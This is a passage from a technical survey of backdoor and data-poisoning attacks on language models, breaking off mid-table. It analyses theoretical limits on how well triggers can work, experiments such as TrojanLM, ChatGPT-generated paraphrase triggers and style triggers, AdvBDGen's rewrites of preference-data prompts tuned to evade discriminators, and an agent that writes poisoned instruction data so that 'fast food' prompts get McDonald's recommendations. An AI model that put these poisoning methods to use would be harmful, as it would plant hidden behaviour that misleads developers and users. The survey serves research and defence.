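The attacker also needs the triggered inputs to resemble the poisoned texts from training. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) proves a lower bound on the success rate of an attack on image classifiers. If the victim misses the target label on a share δ of inputs like the poisoned training images, and the later triggered images are at total variation distance ε from those inputs, the success rate is at least 1 − δ − ε. With δ = 3% and ε = 10%, the success rate is at least 87%. The proof doesn't depend on the inputs being images. BGMAttack may lose some success because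 its quality filter covers only the training texts, so the later triggered inputs may differ from them.

### How the limit applies to different triggers

Suppose that every triggered text contains two chosen words, and that one clean text in a million contains both. The set of texts with both words has probability 1 under Q and 0.000001 under P, so the distance is at least 0.999999, whatever the rest of the text says. An attacker who uses rare keyword pairs, as in TrojanLM, can therefore make the wording as natural as they like without lowering the maximum possible success rate. More common words give a weaker guarantee. If 3% of clean comments mention both Alice and Bob, those names alone guarantee only that the distance is at least 0.97.

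A requested style also keeps the distance large if few clean texts share it. Biblical prose, for example, is rare in film reviews, but it would be a poor trigger on a forum about scripture, where clean texts are more likely to use it.

Fluency and attack success conflict when the generator's style is the only signal, as it may be in BGMAttack and in Li and colleagues' continuations. If a generator wrote exactly as people do, P and Q would be identical, and the backdoor couldn't fire more often on triggered texts than on clean ones. A better generator therefore makes the trigger harder to notice but also harder to learn. Real attacks may keep some other signal that better prose doesn't remove, such as the position of an added sentence or the length it adds.

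The distance also shrinks if innocent users take up the same generator. Suppose a share λ of the clean inputs now comes from people who use it just as the attacker does. The clean distribution becomes a mixture of P and Q, and

$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\lambda)P+\lambda Q,\;Q\big)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the original distance is 0.9 and 40% of clean reviews come from the generator, the new distance is 0.54. The backdoor might still fire on 90% of triggered reviews, but it would fire equally often on the clean generated ones. If it fires on 2% of human-written reviews, the overall false activation rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 90%, or about 37%, which the owner would surely notice.

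Unpoisoned generated text in the training data could stop the victim model from learning the backdoor. For example, a training set might contain 100 generated negative reviews that the attacker has labelled positive and 400 that are labelled correctly. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, learning the backdoor would raise its training error, because most of the generated reviews are labelled negative.

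NURA's cross-trigger training creates a similar conflict on purpose, so that the distance can come only from the match between a trigger sentence and the text it was written for.

### TrojanLM's theoretical argument

Zhang and colleagues explain TrojanLM by describing the tampered model as two functions, a normal one for clean texts and a malicious one for texts with the trigger. They cite a theorem that Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT-2, can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, provided that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. This holds even if each layer has only two attention heads of size one and four hidden nodes. They conclude that a Transformer can represent both functions as long as the distributions of triggered and clean texts do not overlap much.

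That condition agrees with the limit derived above, because the overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance. TrojanLM meets it by combining ordinary words that rarely occur together in clean texts. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It does not specify the number of layers, so the network might be far deeper than BERT. It also does not show that training will find the weights, or how many poisoned texts that would take. In TrojanLM's experiments, BERT and XLNet often reacted to one keyword alone until the researchers added counter-examples, even though a Transformer can check for both if the theorem applies.

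The rest of their argument concerns training. Let ℓ(θ) be the loss on clean texts and ℓ′(θ) the loss on triggered ones. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell'(\theta)$$

Zhang and colleagues cite a result that for small ε the minimum of this mixture tends to lie close to the minimum of ℓ. They infer that an attacker who retrains a clean model on poisoned data is likely to reach the mixture's minimum. The result assumes convex losses, for which the loss halfway between two solutions is never higher than the average of their losses. They concede that most language models don't have convex losses, but argue that straight-line pieces can approximate the activation functions in these models.

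A network's loss can be non-convex even when the network is built from straight-line pieces. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, with no activation function, has a squared error of (w₁w₂ − 1)² when it is trained to return 1 for an input of 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an error of 0, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives an error of 1.

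Even for convex losses, a minimum that hardly moves would explain why the model stays accurate on clean texts, but not why the backdoor works. A toy example shows what else has to hold. Suppose one weight v controls the response to the trigger. Triggered texts pull it towards 1 with the loss (v − 1)², and clean texts pull it towards 0 with the loss cv², where c is large if clean texts often involve this weight. The minimum of the mixture is at

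$$v=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,c}$$

For text completion, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 2.5% of the data, so ε = 0.025. With c = 1, the weight v is 0.025 and there is practically no backdoor. With c = 0.001, v is 0.96, because the clean data barely counteract even this small amount of poison. The rarity of the trigger is therefore more likely to explain TrojanLM's success than the closeness of the two minima.

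The argument assumes a small ε, which doesn't fit TrojanLM's main training method. That method weights the average triggered loss four times as heavily as the average clean loss, so ε is effectively 0.8. The argument fits the side experiment with ordinary data poisoning better.

Other theoretical work studies learnability directly, though in simplified settings. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's errors for a finite number of training samples. The distribution of the clean data, the trigger and the poisoning rate jointly determine how well an attack succeeds. A trigger of fixed size works best when it shifts inputs in the direction where clean data become sparse fastest, which fits the advantage of rare keyword combinations.

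*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) models the clean data as two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. It defines a "budget curve", the smallest trigger strength α that reaches a chosen success rate when a fraction π of the data is poisoned, and studies it for very small π in the form α ∝ π^(−γ). If γ were 1/2, an attacker with a quarter as much poisoned data would need a trigger twice as strong, and in this setup a stronger trigger is also more visible. That trade-off doesn't carry over directly to text, where a rare pair of ordinary words can be a strong signal for the victim model without looking odd to a reader.

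### Detecting machine-written text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved the same inequality for a different problem. They wanted to know how well any program could distinguish machine-written text from human text. With M and H for the two distributions, the share of machine texts that a detector flags (TPR) and the share of human texts it wrongly flags (FPR) satisfy

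$$\mathrm{TPR}\le\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{TV}(M,H)$$

A backdoored victim is a detector in this sense, with triggered texts in place of machine-written ones. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% needs a distance of at least 0.89, and the same bound applies to a backdoor with 90% success and 1% false activation. An attacker who measures 95% success and 3% false activation has therefore shown that the distance is at least 0.92 and that some classifier can separate the triggered texts from the clean ones. This means no trigger can be both highly effective and invisible to every possible classifier. However, a defender still has to find such a classifier without knowing, as the attacker does, which texts are poisoned.

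Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to become harder as language models improve. They compared web text with text from four sizes of GPT-2, and the estimated distance between the two fell as the models grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted all word pieces into five groups and recorded only the group of each piece. This grouping cannot increase the distance, so their figures tend to understate it. The downward trend supports their expectation but does not prove it, and it comes from a single old family of models.

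Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector may see more than one text from the same source. If a single sample gives a distance δ, on the order of 1/δ² independent samples are enough for reliable detection, however small δ is. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a generator's sentences and 45% of human ones, a distance of 0.1. If the sentences are independent and a detector counts how many contain the phrase, the distance grows to about 0.24 for ten sentences and 0.68 for a hundred.

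Their experiments support this. A simple classifier's score rose from 73% to 97%, on a scale where 50% is guessing, when it was given pairs of texts instead of single ones. They also estimated that the best possible detector would improve from 58% to 97% if it used six-word sequences instead of single words. Part of the second gain may come from the counting method. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a small collection, so even two samples from the same author would look different.

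Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are not independent and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays. Chakraborty and colleagues cover dependent sentences, but the number of sentences needed for detection grows with the dependence. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) considers machine text that is partly human-like. In its proof, a human-like share α reduces the usable distance from δ to (1 − α)δ, so text that is half human-like must be about four times as long to be detected. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, finds no contradiction between the two 2023 papers, because one deals with distributions that move closer together and the other with using more evidence to detect the difference that remains. He adds that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that the detector's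 error need not fall to zero without further assumptions.

Longer texts help both the victim and the defender. A paraphrase of a long review contains more small traces of the generator than a rewritten sentence from SST-2, so a backdoor that relies on these traces should be easier to learn on long texts. But the victim has to classify each input separately, while a defender can sometimes pool many texts from one account or website. An attacker who lowers the distance per text to 0.3 limits the backdoor's success rate to 30% plus the false activation rate, yet the pooled texts may still reveal the attack. The defender loses this advantage if the poisoned texts are scattered among clean ones and the defender can't tell which texts belong together.

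Schnell also stresses that there is no single distribution of human writing. He cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. The rate fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary. A low average rate of false activation could likewise hide a high rate within one group. If a backdoor fires on 40% of the texts from a group that makes up 5% of users, and on nobody else's, the overall rate is 2%.

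### Visible to a classifier, visible to a reader

A reader notices only some features of a text, such as grammar, tone and whether a sentence fits its surroundings. If φ(x) stands for the features of text x that a reader takes in, the distance available to that reader cannot exceed the full one:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\varphi(P),\varphi(Q)\big)\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) uses this rule in a proof about rewriting machine text repeatedly until it approaches human text. If the trigger were the generator's habits, an attacker who fully succeeded at such rewriting would remove the trigger too. But the attacker only needs the reader's distance to be small, and the full distance can stay near 1. A fluent sentence with a rare pair of keywords achieves both.

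Classifiers can't use the full distance either. Sadasivan and colleagues define a "computational" version of total variation, which takes the maximum only over functions that a computer can evaluate efficiently. They introduced it because language models choose words using pseudorandom numbers. In principle this makes the models' output almost perfectly recognisable, but no practical program could exploit it without knowing the starting value of the random number generator. The victim is also a practical program, so the computational distance limits its success more tightly than the full distance does.

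A trigger that readers miss may still be detectable by a classifier, and vice versa. Readers know that a solar eclipse doesn't drop frozen light on a forest, but a small text classifier may miss the error. A classifier can, however, combine slight differences in word frequency that no reader would consciously notice. Even if a classifier could detect a particular keyword pair perfectly, it would be hard to find that classifier without knowing the words, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words contains about 1.25 billion pairs.

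## Poisoning experiments on classifiers, translation and question answering

The distance between triggered and clean texts limits how well a backdoor can work, but it takes experiments to measure how close a trained victim model comes to that limit. The experiments below date from 2020 to 2023, and their victim models, mostly BERT and its relatives, are small by current standards. Their success rates are therefore better read as historical results than as estimates for current models.

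### The same keywords with and without a sentence

Zhang and colleagues compared TrojanLM, which generates a sentence around the trigger keywords, with random insertion, which scatters the same keywords through the text. Because the keywords are the same, the comparison tests whether the generated sentence strengthens the backdoor. In both attacks, the attacker tampers with a pretrained model at a poisoning rate of 2.5%. The victim then adds a classifier on top of the model and trains it on clean data.

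The table gives attack success rates against BERT on toxic-comment detection when the victim trains only the new classifier and leaves BERT's own weights unchanged. Some backdoors make the system label harmless comments as toxic, and others make it label toxic comments as harmless.

| Keywords | Output the attacker wants | Generated sentence | Random insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noun | Toxic | 99.3% | 49.0% |
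| Noun and verb | Toxic | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| Noun and adjective | Toxic | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| One noun | Harmless | 98.5% | 71.0% |
| Noun and verb | Harmless | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Noun and adjective | Harmless | 97.3% | 97.8% |

The sentence adds 50 points in one direction and 27 in the other when used with a single noun. With two keywords, it adds at most 12 points, and none when the aim is to hide toxic comments. Random insertion leads in the last row by 4 of the 800 test comments, too few to matter.

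However, the results for two keywords may overstate how well random insertion works compared with TrojanLM. TrojanLM uses counter-examples to teach the victim that both words must be present, a rule that Zhang and colleagues, in their discussion of defences, say random insertion ignores. If random insertion's victims saw no counter-examples, they may have learned the easier rule that either word alone sets off the backdoor. A second keyword would then give random insertion another chance to work, but give TrojanLM another condition to meet. The table fits this explanation, since adding a keyword raises every rate for random insertion and lowers every rate for TrojanLM.

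The single-noun results come from only four nouns: "Alice", "shuttle", "cage" and "noodles". The rates are probably averages over these four, so one or two nouns that BERT failed to learn could explain much of the gap.

Fine-tuning all of BERT's weights on clean comments lowered TrojanLM's success rates by only 0.3 to 3.8 points. On XLNet, they fell by at most 4.4 points, and the model still gave the attacker's output on at least 86.3% of triggered comments. The attacker doesn't need comments from the victim's own site. When the attacker trained on tweets instead, with a poisoning rate of 5%, TrojanLM succeeded on 89.5% to 97.3% of triggered Wikipedia comments.

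For question answering, Zhang and colleagues used SQuAD, a standard dataset in which the model answers questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. The attacker inserts a trigger sentence into the paragraph and succeeds if the model takes its answer from that sentence. After full fine-tuning, TrojanLM succeeded on 83.0% of paragraphs when the trigger keyword was one noun, 92.5% when the keywords were a noun and a verb, and 87.9% when they were a noun and an adjective. Random insertion succeeded on 72.2%, 70.2% and 69.4%, respectively. With XLNet as the victim, TrojanLM succeeded on 78.8% with one noun and over 97% with two keywords.

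How much of these 11-to-22-point gaps the backdoor causes is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how often a clean model takes its answer from the inserted sentence. A full sentence contains more words the model can choose from than one or two scattered keywords do, and it may be plausible enough as an answer that even a model with no backdoor would select it.

In question answering, the attack also transferred less well between datasets. When the attacker prepared it with CNN news articles instead of Wikipedia, it succeeded 95.8% to 98.5% of the time, but the model answered only 58% to 59% of clean questions exactly right, compared with 80.1% for a clean model. An owner would notice such a drop.

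In text completion, GPT-2 continues a prompt, and the attack succeeds if a separate classifier finds at least one toxic sentence in the continuation.

| Keywords | Generated sentence, partial fine-tuning | Random insertion, partial fine-tuning | Generated sentence, full fine-tuning | Random insertion, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noun | 97.0% | 86.0% | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Noun and verb | 94.9% | 89.6% | 78.8% | 60.1% |
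| Noun and adjective | 94.0% | 89.8% | 79.8% | 69.9% |

Full fine-tuning on 100,000 clean passages weakens the attacks far more here than in toxic-comment detection. It weakens random insertion most, so the lead of generated sentences grows from 4–11 points to 10–26 points. Models poisoned with generated sentences also produce toxic text less often after clean prompts. With a one-noun trigger and full fine-tuning, TrojanLM's victim model did so after 0.4% of clean prompts, compared with 4.4% for random insertion.

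Part of TrojanLM's success comes from tampering with the model. When Zhang and colleagues only planted poisoned texts in GPT-2's fine-tuning data, at the same rate of 2.5%, the success rate under full fine-tuning was 60.2% to 73.0%, 7 to 14 points lower than for the tampered model.

The attacker also needs to know what the victim will use the model for. Zhang and colleagues backdoored one BERT model for both toxic-comment detection and question answering. The attack succeeded on more than 92% of the questions, but the model flagged only 43.5% to 49.7% of the harmless comments it was supposed to call toxic. A more complicated trigger rule, which required exactly one of two keywords to appear, also lowered the success rate in question answering, to 41.1% with a noun and a verb and 49.0% with a noun and an adjective.

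### Continuations from an LSTM and from GPT-2

Li and colleagues tested triggers without chosen keywords, and their attacker only poisoned data. To test toxic comment detection, they fine-tuned BERT on about 29,000 comments, half of them toxic. With 292 poisoned comments (1%), continuations from the LSTM made BERT classify up to 99.4% of toxic comments as harmless. Continuations from PPLM, which steers GPT-2 towards a topic, reached 97% with 876 poisoned comments (3%) and a maximum length of 40 word pieces. Shorter continuations worked less well. In both cases, BERT's score on clean comments stayed within 0.1 points of a clean model's.

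Li and colleagues don't report a clean model's results on the same altered comments, so if the continuations did replace half of each comment, some of these successes may not be due to the backdoor.

Translation and question answering provide better evidence than classification because the attack succeeds only if the model produces one particular sentence or answer, which a clean model would almost never do by accident.

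The translation backdoor makes an English–French system add a French sentence that sends readers to a website for information about an election. Li and colleagues trained a pretrained system for one more pass over about 40.8 million sentence pairs, some of them poisoned. LSTM triggers succeeded on more than 92% of test sentences at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. PPLM triggers with a maximum length of 20 succeeded on more than 95% at a poisoning rate of about 0.5%, and translation quality hardly changed.

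In this dataset, 0.2% is about 82,000 sentence pairs, and even the lowest rate that Li and colleagues tried with generated sentences, 0.08%, meant about 33,000. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a few hundred planted pairs would be enough. They might be if success depends on the number of poisoned texts rather than their share of the data.

In question answering, the generated text is the question, and the attacker plants an unrelated sentence, a proverb about apples, in the paragraph. The victim model should answer "apple" whenever the generator wrote the question. To use this backdoor against other people, the attacker would have to get them to copy a generated question. The table gives the share of generated questions for which BERT returned exactly the planted answer. The PPLM figures cover three maximum lengths.

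| Poisoning rate | LSTM, beam width 10 | LSTM, greedy decoding | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 88.7% | 91.0% | not tested |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.3% | not tested |
| 0.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 91.1–92.2% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 92.1–92.7% |
| 3% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 95.2–96.5% |

At 0.5%, PPLM is about 7 points behind the LSTM. The LSTM reached 95% with 78 poisoned questions, while PPLM needed 2,526 to do about as well. The paper's abstract also reports 91% with only 27 poisoned samples, but that result is from a separate attack that swaps letters for lookalike characters.

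Li and colleagues attribute PPLM's lower rate to GPT-2's more natural prose. This explanation agrees with the theoretical argument that better prose leaves a weaker signal. However, the two generators differ in much more than fluency, and the LSTM's questions can be very odd. One of the paper's samples is "Where he was used?", which any classifier could easily tell from a human question.

Among the LSTM's triggers, those made with greedy decoding worked best for toxic comments, those made with a beam width of 10 worked better in translation, and neither was consistently ahead in question answering. Greedy decoding should give the clumsier sentences, so these results don't support a simple rule that worse prose makes a better trigger.

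Li and colleagues claim that their attack outperforms earlier work, and they support this with a table comparing their LSTM result, rounded up to 100%, with figures from three older papers. The table lists 96% at a poisoning rate of 1% for Dai and Chen's fixed sentence, 90% at about 10% for an attack that combines two very different sentences, and 92% with no poisoning rate given for an attack that uses a special word sequence.

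These results are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models and tasks. Dai and Chen attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews, the 92% comes from a small convolutional network that recognised attitudes in sentences, and Li and colleagues attacked BERT on toxic comments. The 1% poisoning rate meant 100 poisoned reviews for Dai and Chen but 292 poisoned comments for Li and colleagues. Any of these differences could explain a gap of 4 points. The table also omits the PPLM result, which was lower and needed three times as much poison, although PPLM wrote better prose than the LSTM generator. In Li and colleagues' data, a small pool of recurring human-written sentences worked as well as the LSTM's sentences.

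### Paraphrases compared with fixed triggers

*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* offers a fairer test because it runs competing attacks on the same datasets and victim models. It compares its paraphrasing attack, BGMAttack, with attacks that use rare words, a fixed sentence about a 3D film, back-translation through Google Translate, or a syntactic trigger. The syntactic attack rewrites each text into an uncommon sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause.

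All the attacks poison about 15% of the training set and give the poisoned examples wrong labels. The first figure in each cell of the table is the attack success rate against BERT right after training on the poisoned data, and the second is the rate after three more passes over clean data.

| Dataset (average length in words) | Fixed sentence | Syntactic trigger | Back-translation | ChatGPT paraphrase |
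|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (19) | 100% → 99.8% | 97.6% → 82.1% | 83.8% → 46.8% | 90.2% → 56.1% |
| AG News (38) | 100% → 100% | 99.4% → 88.6% | 95.4% → 56.7% | 98.2% → 84.7% |
| Amazon (79) | 100% → 100% | 43.7% → 41.9% | 98.1% → 73.8% | 99.4% → 92.8% |
| Yelp (136) | 99.6% → 99.6% | 42.6% → 39.9% | 98.6% → 79.6% | 99.5% → 96.5% |
| IMDb (231) | 99.4% → 99.4% | 58.2% → 38.6% | 98.7% → 78.3% | 99.5% → 88.0% |

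Before the extra training, ChatGPT's paraphrases average 97.3% and the fixed sentence 99.8%. Nearly all of the difference comes from SST-2, where the texts are only a sentence long. On SST-2, the paraphrases also lower BERT's accuracy on clean sentences from 91.9% to 86.4%, while the fixed sentence lowers it only to 91.1%. The syntactic trigger beats the paraphrases on the two datasets with short texts but fails on longer reviews, because its rewriting method can't handle several sentences.

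The attacks differ much more after further clean training. The fixed sentence still averages 99.7%, but the paraphrases drop to 83.6%. A likely reason is that clean reviews never contain the fixed sentence, so training on them doesn't teach the victim to ignore it. A paraphrase's signal is a slightly unusual mix of ordinary words, which clean texts also contain, so training on those texts changes how the victim responds to it. The paper does not report how often a clean model misclassifies ChatGPT's paraphrases, so some of the remaining 56% on SST-2 may be ordinary mistakes.

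BERT learned the paraphrase trigger better on longer texts, as theory would suggest. The paper's other victim model, an older network called a BiLSTM, showed the opposite trend, with the paraphrases succeeding on 98.5% of SST-2 sentences but only 92.5% of the longer IMDb reviews. The BiLSTM classified only 77% of SST-2 sentences correctly even without poisoning, so its ordinary errors may have inflated the 98.5% figure. Its results also need some caution because the AG News figures for the syntactic trigger and back-translation match the SST-2 figures to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

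At a poisoning rate of 15%, even a weak signal can reach nearly 100% success, so the first figures in the table are weak evidence of which trigger is easier to learn. In the paper's tests at lower rates on AG News, the paraphrases reached 91.0% success at 3%, which is still about 3,300 articles. Dai and Chen's fifteen-word sentence had a higher success rate with 100 poisoned film reviews, although the task and victim model were different.

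The choice of generator made surprisingly little difference to attack success. BART, the summarising model, averaged a 96.9% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by an average of only 0.9 points, half as much as ChatGPT, even though the paper's sample of its output is a string of broken fragments. ChatGPT's fluency may still help to hide the trigger from readers.

### Requested styles with correct labels

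*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* tests the harder clean-label setting with a poisoning rate of 1%. The victim model is RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. Every attack in the next table uses the paper's method of selecting the most effective poison, and each figure is the average of three runs. HSOL and ToxiGen are datasets for detecting abusive language.

| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
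|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 9.0% | 6.8% | 27.6% | 77.2% |
| Fixed sentence | 86.1% | 99.3% | 89.8% | 100% |
| Syntactic trigger | 51.8% | 93.6% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Biblical style, older style-transfer model | 45.0% | 40.0% | 79.1% | 80.4% |
| Biblical style, GPT-3.5 | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| "Gen-Z" style, GPT-3.5 | 96.6% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 99.6% |
| Sports commentator, GPT-3.5 | 97.5% | 95.8% | 91.9% | 99.4% |
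| No requested style, GPT-3.5 | 39.7% | 85.4% | 50.3% | 96.1% |

The three requested styles beat the fixed sentence by 10 or 11 points on film reviews and by 2 to 9 points on ToxiGen. On HSOL, only the biblical style beats it. On AG News, the fixed sentence reaches 100%, while GPT-3.5's texts range from 96.1% to 99.9%. GPT-3.5 is clearly better than the older style-transfer model at producing a biblical style that victim models can learn.

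AG News may be easy to poison just because it is large. A 1% poisoning rate means about 1,080 articles in AG News and about 69 sentences in SST-2. Even the rare-word trigger, which barely worked on film reviews, succeeded on 77.2% of the news articles.

The comparison depends heavily on the selection step. The paper also lists lower figures for SST-2 at the same rate, apparently from runs without selection. In those figures, the fixed sentence succeeds on only 19.2% of reviews, the biblical style on 92.0% and the tweet style on 26.1%. Depending on the style, an attacker who can't select poison this way could therefore gain far more from requesting a style than the table suggests.

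When both attacks use 1% poison, GPT-3.5's rewriting without a requested style is 46 points behind the fixed sentence on SST-2 and 39 points behind on ToxiGen. These results contradict the paper's claim that, for all styles and datasets, LLMBkd does as well with 1% poison as the older attacks do with 5%. The claim fits the biblical style much better.

The test texts also differ. The fixed-sentence attack adds its trigger to an existing negative review, so the review's sentiment is known. LLMBkd relies on GPT-3.5 to write a new negative review. If GPT-3.5 writes a lukewarm one instead, the victim model could be right to label it "positive", and the attack would still be counted as a success. Testing a clean model on the same texts would show how often this happens, but the paper's comparison doesn't include those results. The problem is smaller for news topics, where GPT-3.5 rewords an existing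 story.

### What fluency costs in success

Fluency alone doesn't determine how well a trigger works. BART's broken summaries and ChatGPT's polished paraphrases succeed about equally often, and GPT-3.5's texts are fluent whether they sound like the Bible or have no distinctive style. The texts differ instead in how distinct they are from the clean data. Reviews in biblical English are very distinct from it, and as a trigger they can match or beat a fixed sentence.

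Requiring a trigger to be both fluent and inconspicuous can make the attack less effective. The attacker may need more poisoned texts, as with PPLM in question answering, or the backdoor may fade when the victim continues training on clean data, as with ChatGPT's paraphrases. Headline success rates often don't reflect these problems, because they come from experiments with plenty of poison and no further training. When labels are correct and poison is scarce, as in LLMBkd's film reviews, a plain paraphrase may fail more often than it works.

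### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these four papers documents a real attack with generated triggers. In every experiment, the researchers poisoned their own copy of a public dataset or tampered with their own copy of a model. Li and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia hoaxes to show that an attacker could plant text where developers will collect it, but that research is evidence of false text on the web, not of a backdoor. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* argues that motivated attackers will soon use such methods if they don't already, but it gives no example.

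The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack. A single misclassified review or comment looks like any other mistake, and with input-specific triggers, the misclassified texts share no phrase that would make the model's owner suspect a backdoor.

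## Poisoning experiments on instruction-tuned language models

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further to follow requests, usually on instructions paired with good responses. A backdoor in an assistant affects the text it writes, for example by making it recommend one brand, add a link to an answer or comply with a harmful request. The attacker typically poisons the training data with instructions that contain the trigger, each paired with a response that shows the behaviour.

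The distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poison is less clear for instruction-tuned models. A response that calls McDonald's an AI company is plainly false, but one that recommends McDonald's to someone who wants a quick meal is reasonable, and a person checking the data would probably let it pass. The experiments below include both kinds. The victims are mostly open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, along with OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and none is still at the frontier.

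### Judging success in free text

Researchers can check a classifier's output against the target label, but judging whether an attack worked on free text takes interpretation. If the attacker wants a particular link to appear, a text search is enough, because a clean model would almost never produce that link by chance. A search can also find a brand name, but a clean model will sometimes mention the brand anyway. A search can't reliably find harmful advice, so researchers have another model judge the responses.

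Such a judge can err in both directions. Suppose it recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures. A true success rate a then appears as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}}=s\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a backdoor that works 60% of the time appears to work 61% of the time, but one that never works still appears to work 10% of the time. Running the judge on an unpoisoned model's answers to the same triggered prompts gives an estimate of f. To estimate s, people have to read a sample of the responses and decide which ones count as successes.

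### Triggers trained against two classifiers

Many developers tune their assistants on preference data, which pairs each prompt with two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on this data. The attacker rewrites some prompts and swaps their labels, so that the harmful response counts as the preferred one, but can't edit the responses or see the victim model's weights. The victim model is trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

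The generator is a language model that rewrites prompts while keeping their meaning. It trains alongside a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. With only one discriminator, the generator often reverted to a static trigger, inserting the same string into every prompt, presumably because a fixed string is the easiest signal to recognise.

The researchers therefore used two discriminators, Mistral 7B and the much smaller TinyLlama 1.1B, and trained them at the same time. The larger model picks up subtle patterns sooner. The generator does best with rewrites that the larger model recognises and the smaller one misses, which rules out a fixed string because both learn it quickly. For each prompt p, the generator writes two versions, and each version p′ receives the score

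$$S(p',p)=\mathrm{sim}(p',p)-\alpha\,e_{\text{strong}}(p')+\beta\,e_{\text{weak}}(p')$$

where sim measures how close the two texts are in meaning, the two e terms are the discriminators' errors, and α and β are weights. The paper prints the error terms with the opposite signs, but its text describes the goal as written here. The generator then trains, again with DPO, to prefer the version with the higher score.

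Suppose α = β = 1 and two rewrites both have a similarity of 0.9. The first contains a stock phrase that both discriminators recognise with an error of 0.05, so it scores 0.9. The second is subtler, with an error of 0.1 for the larger discriminator and 0.5 for the smaller one, so it scores 1.3 and is preferred.

The discriminators also receive "good" rewrites, which have the same label as untouched prompts. If the same generator writes these, as seems likely, the discriminators can't separate the labels by the general patterns in its writing alone, much as TrojanLM's counter-examples ruled out a simpler rule. But the victim could still learn those patterns unless its training data also include harmless rewrites.

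Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 1% to 5% of 75,077 preference samples, or about 750 to 3,750 prompts. On the same Mistral 7B victim, they also tried a neutral fixed sentence and a plain informal paraphrase as triggers. The generated triggers were slightly harder to install than the fixed sentence but worked about as well. The informal paraphrase was a poor trigger until they trained the paraphraser against the two discriminators. The paper plots success rates on axes that run to about 60%, so even the fixed sentence fell well short of the 90% or more that is common with classifiers. The victim's task is harder than a classifier's because it must produce a harmful response that fits each new prompt.

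The attack also worked on Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, which were not used in training the generator. In the AAAI 2026 version of the paper, Pathmanathan and colleagues add a test on a second preference dataset, from Anthropic, with 42,537 samples.

Testing only one rewrite per prompt may understate the danger, because an attacker who types the prompts can try another rewrite if the first fails. Across 100 rewrites of each of 512 test prompts, 40% to 60% of the rewrites activated the backdoor on average, compared with 10% to 20% for the informal paraphraser.

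To score the responses, the researchers used a reward model trained on unpoisoned preferences. It gives each response a number r, and the difference between two such numbers predicts which response a person would prefer:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The paper's "poison score" is the reward for the victim's response to the original prompt minus the reward for its response to the triggered one. A difference of 1 means the reward model predicts that people would prefer the response to the original prompt 73% of the time. A victim that behaved badly with and without the trigger would get a low score, so the measure partly controls for false activation. However, it doesn't show how often the victim misbehaves without a trigger, and the paper's main text doesn't report that rate.

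The attack success rate comes from the same reward model after calibration. The researchers found its results consistent with GPT-4's ratings. As evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people, they cite an earlier study that used the same rating method but checked it against human judgments of different responses.

### An agent that picks a phrase to suit the topic

*AutoBackdoor* gives most of the attacker's work to an agent, here a language model that works through a task in steps and reviews its own output. Given a topic and a target behaviour, the agent proposes a trigger phrase, then writes instructions containing the phrase and responses showing the behaviour. It checks each pair, revises awkward ones up to three times and discards those that still fail. A complete run with 100 poisoned pairs took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor and cost about two cents in fees for the agent's model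 and roughly 30 cents in computing time.

The agent chooses the phrase once and repeats it word for word in every poisoned instruction, so the trigger is static even though the text around it is new each time. In the main example, the phrase is "fast food" and the attacker wants the victim model to recommend McDonald's. Ordinary users who ask about fast food activate this backdoor without knowing it, so the attacker doesn't need to send any prompts.

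The researchers mixed 10 to 200 poisoned pairs with 1,000 clean ones. They also ran several fixed-trigger attacks on the same victim models, including one that puts a nonsense word at the start or end of the instruction and another that starts it with an unrelated phrase. The table gives success rates for 10, 100 and 200 poisoned pairs.

| Target behaviour | Victim | Nonsense word | Unrelated phrase | Agent's phrase |
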